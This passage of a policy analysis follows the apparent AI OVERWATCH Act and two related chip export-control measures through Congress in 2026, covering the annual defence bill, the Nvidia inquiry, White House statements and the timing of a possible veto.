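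Under the House text, BIS could not raise the thresholds to allow a B200 sale until December 21, 2028. It would then have to give Congress 30 days' notice of the sale itself, so it could not approve one before January 20, 2029, the day Trump's term ends.

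## From the committee to the annual defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act on January 21, 2026. The bill then needed a vote in the full House, which it apparently never got. Six months later, a press item reposted by Senator Jim Banks's office (2026) still described it only as having advanced from the committee. By then, supporters in both chambers were trying to add it to the defence bill, and they were still trying on December 7.

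### Why the House bill stalled

After a committee approves a bill, the chairman files a written report and the bill goes on the House calendar. It is unclear whether Mast filed a report on H.R. 6875, but filing one would not have forced the majority leaders to schedule a vote.

Those leaders had a reason to wait, since the committee's vote was "likely to open a rift" with the Trump administration over the H200, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026). The House did pass another chip bill, the Remote Access Security Act, by a wide margin the same month. But that bill would give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) more power, while Mast's would limit how the administration used the power it already had.

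The 42 to 2 margin in committee may even have made the leaders more cautious, because a bill that might pass with Democratic votes would have set House Republicans against their own president in an election year.

### The Senate bill and Mast's June amendment

Banks, Elizabeth Warren and four other senators introduced their version on April 30, and it faced a similar obstacle. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, largely decides which bills the committee considers. Warren, its senior Democrat, has a prominent place at hearings but cannot schedule a markup. Scott did not publicly support the chip bills until December.

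In June, Mast offered his text as an amendment to the House defence bill. Members submit such amendments to the Rules Committee, which picks the ones the House may vote on. The committee works closely with the majority leaders, so the decision lay with largely the same people who had not scheduled his bill.

The amendment probably did not get into the House's version, since reports from July onwards placed the chip measures in the Senate's bill. The House passed its defence bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Most Democrats voted no because they opposed Trump's war in Iran, so the result is almost no evidence of how much support chip controls had.

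### The Senate defence bill in July

On July 14, news broke that a manager's amendment to the Senate defence bill would contain three chip measures: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act on tracking chips abroad, and the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment. Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the news in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). The next day, Banks announced that he had secured his bill's inclusion, as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported.

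The word "secured" was too strong, because a manager's amendment becomes part of a bill only when the Senate adopts it. On July 14, Democrats voted against starting debate on the defence bill, citing the Iran war and the cost. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House-passed bill with the version from the Senate Armed Services Committee. On November 12, *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (Mollenkamp, 2026) still described the manager's amendment as "proposed".

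On paper, Banks was in a weaker position than a year earlier, when the GAIN AI Act was part of a defence bill that the full Senate had passed. Negotiators had still dropped the act. But he now had broad support from senior senators and the chamber's leaders, according to the item that his office reposted, which inferred this from the inclusion of all three measures.

A dispute over voter identification could also block the defence bill. House Republicans had arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, which would tighten voter identification requirements, before sending the bill to the Senate. Trump had said he would sign no other legislation until Congress sent him that measure, but Senate Republican leaders said they did not have the votes for it. A compromise that can pass the Senate will therefore probably leave it out. If Trump holds to his position after the midterm elections, he will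 have a reason to refuse the defence bill whatever its provisions on Nvidia.

### Beijing's protest and Trump's talks with Xi

Within days, China's government denounced the planned measures as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow (2026) in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

That complaint fits the MATCH Act better than the AI OVERWATCH Act. Beijing had spent months limiting how many H200s Chinese companies could import, so it could hardly call losing them a serious disruption. But Chinese chip factories depend on foreign machines and the foreign engineers who maintain them.

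Trump's diplomacy with Xi Jinping worked against the bill. A president who expects to bargain with China has reason to keep chip sales available as a concession, and a legal ban on Blackwell sales would remove the most valuable one. Huang was close to these talks. Trump invited him on a trip to China in May, and Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer later cited the invitation when he asked what Trump had known about Huang's private life.

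The administration was nevertheless willing to tighten controls just before another meeting with Xi. BIS released its rule on rented chips on November 16. *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (Wang, 2026) reported that the rule gave Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers needed more safeguards. Trump could use that discretion in a negotiation by having Lutnick apply the rule leniently or withdraw it, whereas he would have to go back to Congress before easing or lifting a ban written into law.

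### What the MATCH Act would do

The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing in China of chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron. The Netherlands and Japan have their own export controls on such machines, but the act's sponsors want them to be as strict as the American ones. According to Faisal, US partners would have 150 days to align their rules.

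Washington is presumably threatening to apply its own rules to the foreign companies if the deadline is missed. It can do that where their machines contain American technology, much as it already controls chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

A ban on servicing may matter as much as a ban on sales, because a lithography machine needs spare parts and regular maintenance for as long as a factory uses it. A servicing ban would gradually reduce what Chinese factories could produce with the machines they already have, which a ban on new sales would leave in place.

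Faisal reports that negotiators softened that part. An earlier version would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but the company would now need US permission instead. The change would let the administration decide each case, which is the kind of discretion that the AI OVERWATCH Act would remove for the best chips. An administration that wanted to be lenient with China could approve most applications.

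The two acts have separate histories but depend on each other. Refusing to sell chips to China hurts it only while Chinese factories cannot make enough of their own, and the equipment controls are meant to keep them from doing so. If Huawei's suppliers could buy and maintain all the machines they wanted, a chip ban would become less effective sooner.

The cost would fall mainly on allied companies. ASML has told investors to expect about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Its loss should be smaller, since the act would restrict only some machines and would allow servicing with permission. Dutch and Japanese companies would still lose sales because of a policy that Congress had chosen, and their governments might enforce it loosely if they resented that.

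### How the November inquiry changed the politics

Huang admitted on November 8 to an affair, reportedly with an executive at Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. He resigned on November 12. That day the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, said he supported an investigation into Huang's possible influence on US chip policy. Thune also warned against assumptions about how close Huang was to Trump. The Democratic leaders of both chambers demanded answers, and Hakeem Jeffries asked for a classified briefing for members of Congress.

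Committee chairmen Mast, John Moolenaar and Rick Crawford then asked Huang to sit for a private interview on December 1 and Nvidia's general counsel to do the same the next day. Mast asked Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, to testify on December 3. Scott called Huang before the Banking Committee on the same date and asked Lutnick to appear a week later, though Lutnick's hearing has since moved to December 17. After the private interview, lawmakers accused Huang of "willful blindness," according to Scripps News' *Lawmakers accuse Nvidia CEO of 'willful blindness' to national security risks* (2026).

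Moolenaar connected the affair to the policy debate, telling reporters that Huang had been one of the strongest opponents of export controls and that the allegations shone "a whole new light on that discussion." The reasoning is weak, because Huang's private life has no bearing on his argument that a ban helps Huawei. But members of Congress had also relied on Nvidia's word that its chips were not reaching China illegally, and the inquiry gave them good reason to stop relying on it.

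Investigators suspected both smuggling and remote access at Megaspeed. The suspected smuggling is a better argument for the Chip Security Act than for Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act. The suspected remote access is relevant to Mast's bill too, because the compromise version, as Faisal describes it, also targets Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. Which measure the evidence supported mattered little politically, because the three measures were already in one package and a vote against any of them could look like a vote for Nvidia.

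Some of the other evidence in circulation was less relevant to the bill. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026) cited reports that Ukrainian investigators had found Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer module, in a Russian cruise missile and in attack drones. The bill excludes chips not designed or marketed for data centres, so it would not cover the Jetson, which is made for robots and other machines. US law already bars such exports to Russia for military use, and Nvidia said the modules were available from resellers.

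Republicans also had to consider the election result, which gives Democrats control of Congress in January. Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican on the Banking Committee, predicted on November 24 that "Chairman Elizabeth Warren", who does not currently chair the committee, and some of its Republicans would "put the screws to these people" even if his party lost interest under pressure from Trump. A Republican with doubts about congressional review could therefore accept an 18-month Blackwell ban in December or risk a stricter bill in 2027.

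Talking Points Memo suggested that the chip legislation might attract a veto-proof majority. Judging by the committee vote, that is plausible for a separate chip bill, but it would be much harder for the defence bill. With the same turnout as in July, a two-thirds majority in the House would take 286 votes, 70 more than the bill received. The chip measures could win over some Democrats, but those who voted no because of the Iran war would still have that objection.

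### Scott's endorsement on December 3

By early December, House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the three measures in the final defence bill, and Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, according to Faisal. Negotiators on the defence bill usually ask the chairmen of other committees to clear provisions in their areas. Mast in the House and Scott in the Senate are the chairmen responsible for export controls. Mast had been trying to get the measure through since the previous December.

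Scott agreed on December 3, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang. Politico, as quoted by Political Wire, called this "a significant endorsement." Scott's agreement came exactly a year after Bloomberg Law reported that lawmakers were leaving the GAIN AI Act out of the previous defence bill.

Scott did not explain in detail why he changed his mind, but his opening statement suggests that he was persuaded by concerns about diversion. If advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut," he said, according to the transcript Hendrix published. He also asked whether American companies could handle such technology "without perpetual oversight." These are reasons to track chips and check on companies, but not to give Congress 30 days to block a licence that BIS wants to grant, which Scott accepted as part of the same package.

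Warren, who had backed all three measures for months, summed them up more simply, saying that the United States should not send China chips or the equipment to make them and that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged." Her summary goes further than the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would allow BIS to keep approving H200 sales.

Scott repeated his support in a Fox News interview on December 7. He said the three bills could accompany the next legislation Congress passed and was confident they could pass that month, according to EconoTimes' *Scott Seeks Nvidia Board Testimony as Lawmakers Examine How Chips Reached China* (2026). He wanted Nvidia's board to testify about what it had known. He called for a review of the company's correspondence with the Commerce Department and of changes in how it reported revenue from Southeast Asia.

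### What the White House has said

The administration had taken no public position on the three bills by mid-July. In the weeks after Huang's resignation, senior officials made statements about chip exports that are hard to reconcile.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20 that exports of older Nvidia chips to China needed no further restrictions (ABC News, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). Nine days later, Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett told CNN that the government would tighten controls if chips had reached China, and would apply stricter procedures to sales of the next generation of chips (Deccan Chronicle, *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says*, 2026). Four days after that interview, Huang's admission to senators about smuggling met Hassett's condition.

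Prokerala's *Incoming White House press secretary says China chip exports 'banned by law'* reports that Mike Waltz, the incoming press secretary, said on December 6 that sending advanced American technology to China was "banned by law." The law bans only exports that lack a required licence. BIS can still license H200s for China, and it refuses Blackwell licences only as a matter of policy. The AI OVERWATCH Act would bring the law closer to Waltz's statement, at least for Blackwells.

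Bessent and Hassett may have been talking about different chips. An administration that wants to keep selling H200s could accept a ban on Blackwells, particularly one that lasts only 18 months. It is more likely to object to the 30-day period in which Congress could block other sales, since that would apply to the chips Trump has decided to allow.

Mollman and Feldman note that Trump continued to support Huang in public, but this does not necessarily mean he would oppose the bill. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, expected Trump to sign the defence bill. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), West argued that Trump would have to accept almost anything in it because he wants more military spending and money for the war in Iran.

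Trump's record casts doubt on this, although he has more reason to want the defence bill this time. In December 2020 he vetoed that year's bill, partly because it did not repeal a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits. Congress overrode the veto on January 1, 2021.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, gave up to a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the three chip measures would pass. He expected a bargain in which Trump got Huang back at Nvidia and lawmakers got more control over chips. But Huang had already returned in November, 11 days after resigning, so the bargain would have given Trump something he already had. Senators kept threatening subpoenas after Huang's return. Steinhauser's estimate was also not specific to the AI OVERWATCH Act, since the other two measures could pass without it.

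### The case for a defence bill without chip provisions

Much of the technology industry opposes all three measures, though it lobbies differently on each. Opponents of putting them in the defence bill have two fairly good arguments that do not depend on whether selling chips to China is wise.

One argument against the bill is that BIS can act faster than Congress. BIS put its rule on rented chips into effect three days after releasing it, while Congress has been working on Mast's bill for almost a year. If Chinese companies find a new way around the controls in March 2027, BIS could respond that month, but a statute with fixed thresholds would take longer to correct. Opponents can also say that the administration is already acting on the problems that worry Scott. But BIS can loosen controls just as fast, as it did for the H200 in January, and the bill's supporters mainly want to prevent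 such loosening.

The other argument is that the chip clause will get too little scrutiny as part of the defence bill. Members will vote on the whole bill, probably within days of seeing the final text, and few will reject a year's military policy over a clause about chips. Neither chamber seems to have held a separate floor debate on the AI OVERWATCH Act. A proper debate might have caught the mismatched summer deadlines in Mast's June text.

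Supporters can answer that Mast's committee held a hearing and a markup, and that party leaders had months to schedule a separate vote. This is a fair reply to leaders who now complain about procedure, but a weaker one to ordinary members who have never had the chance to amend the text.

Polling offers little support for opponents' position. In the Reagan National Defense Survey, published on December 3, 57 percent favoured strict government limits on selling China the best American AI chips and 36 percent opposed them. At a defence conference in California on December 5, Banks put the share who did not want to send China the best chips at over 60 percent. He may have been thinking of another question, on which 64 percent wanted chip trade policy to prioritise preventing a Chinese military advantage, while 24 percent preferred letting American companies sell abroad. The figures come from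 Prokerala's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026).

### Where the bill stood on December 7

Congress had not passed the defence bill by December 7, and negotiators had apparently not published the compromise text. Faisal had reported on December 4 that Bloomberg expected the text within days. At the conference on December 5, Banks described the chip measures as "baked into that bill" and as something senators were "about to do." His office released excerpts on December 6.

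After they do, both chambers must pass it. Trump then has the usual ten days, not counting Sundays, and this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. The later the bill reaches him, the less time Congress has to override a veto:

| Bill reaches Trump | Last day to sign or veto | Days left before Congress ends |
|---|---|---:|
| Monday, December 14 | Friday, December 25 | 9 |
| Friday, December 18 | Wednesday, December 30 | 4 |
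| Tuesday, December 22 | Saturday, January 2 | 1 |

If the defence bill reached the president after December 22, his ten days to sign or veto it would run past the end of this Congress, and he could stop it by leaving it unsigned. The chip measures would lapse with it, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again in January.
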